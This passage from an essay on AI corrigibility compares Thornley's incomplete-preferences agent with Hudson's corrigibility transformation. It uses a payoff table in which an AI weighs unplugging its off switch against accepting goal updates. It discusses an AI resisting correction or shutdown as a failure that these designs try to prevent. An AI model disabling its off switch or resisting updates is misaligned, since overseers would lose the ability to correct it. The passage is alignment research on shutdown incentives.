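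Thornley, who denies that any coherence theorem forces agents to have complete preferences, proposes an agent whose preferences are deliberately incomplete. It has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. It prefers 1000 paperclips to 900 if it will be shut down at noon either way, but has no preference between any life that ends at noon and any that ends in the evening. Adding even a million paperclips to the longer life doesn't create a preference, so the agent gains no reason to put off shutdown. Hudson objects that such an agent's choices can depend heavily on what would happen in very unlikely cases, which could make it perform badly or resist correction.

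Hudson's own proposal, the corrigibility transformation of October 2025, keeps completeness but restricts what counts as an outcome. The AI maximizes only its reward for the current step. It can reject any update to its goal without penalty. Its reward for an action is the long-run value it predicts the action would have if it rejected updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them.

Suppose a task is worth 10 and unplugging the off switch first costs 2. With a bonus of 1, the rewards are:

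| | Reject updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 10 | 11 |
| Unplug the switch, then do the task | 8 | 9 |

The AI does the task and accepts updates. Each option has one number, so the AI's choice at each step satisfies the axioms. But the numbers are based on a future in which its goal never changes, even when it is about to accept a change. It might therefore start a ten-year project the day before an update that will end the project. Hudson's proof also covers only basic goals, whose rewards don't depend on which goal the AI has, so it doesn't cover Goldstein's aggregate.
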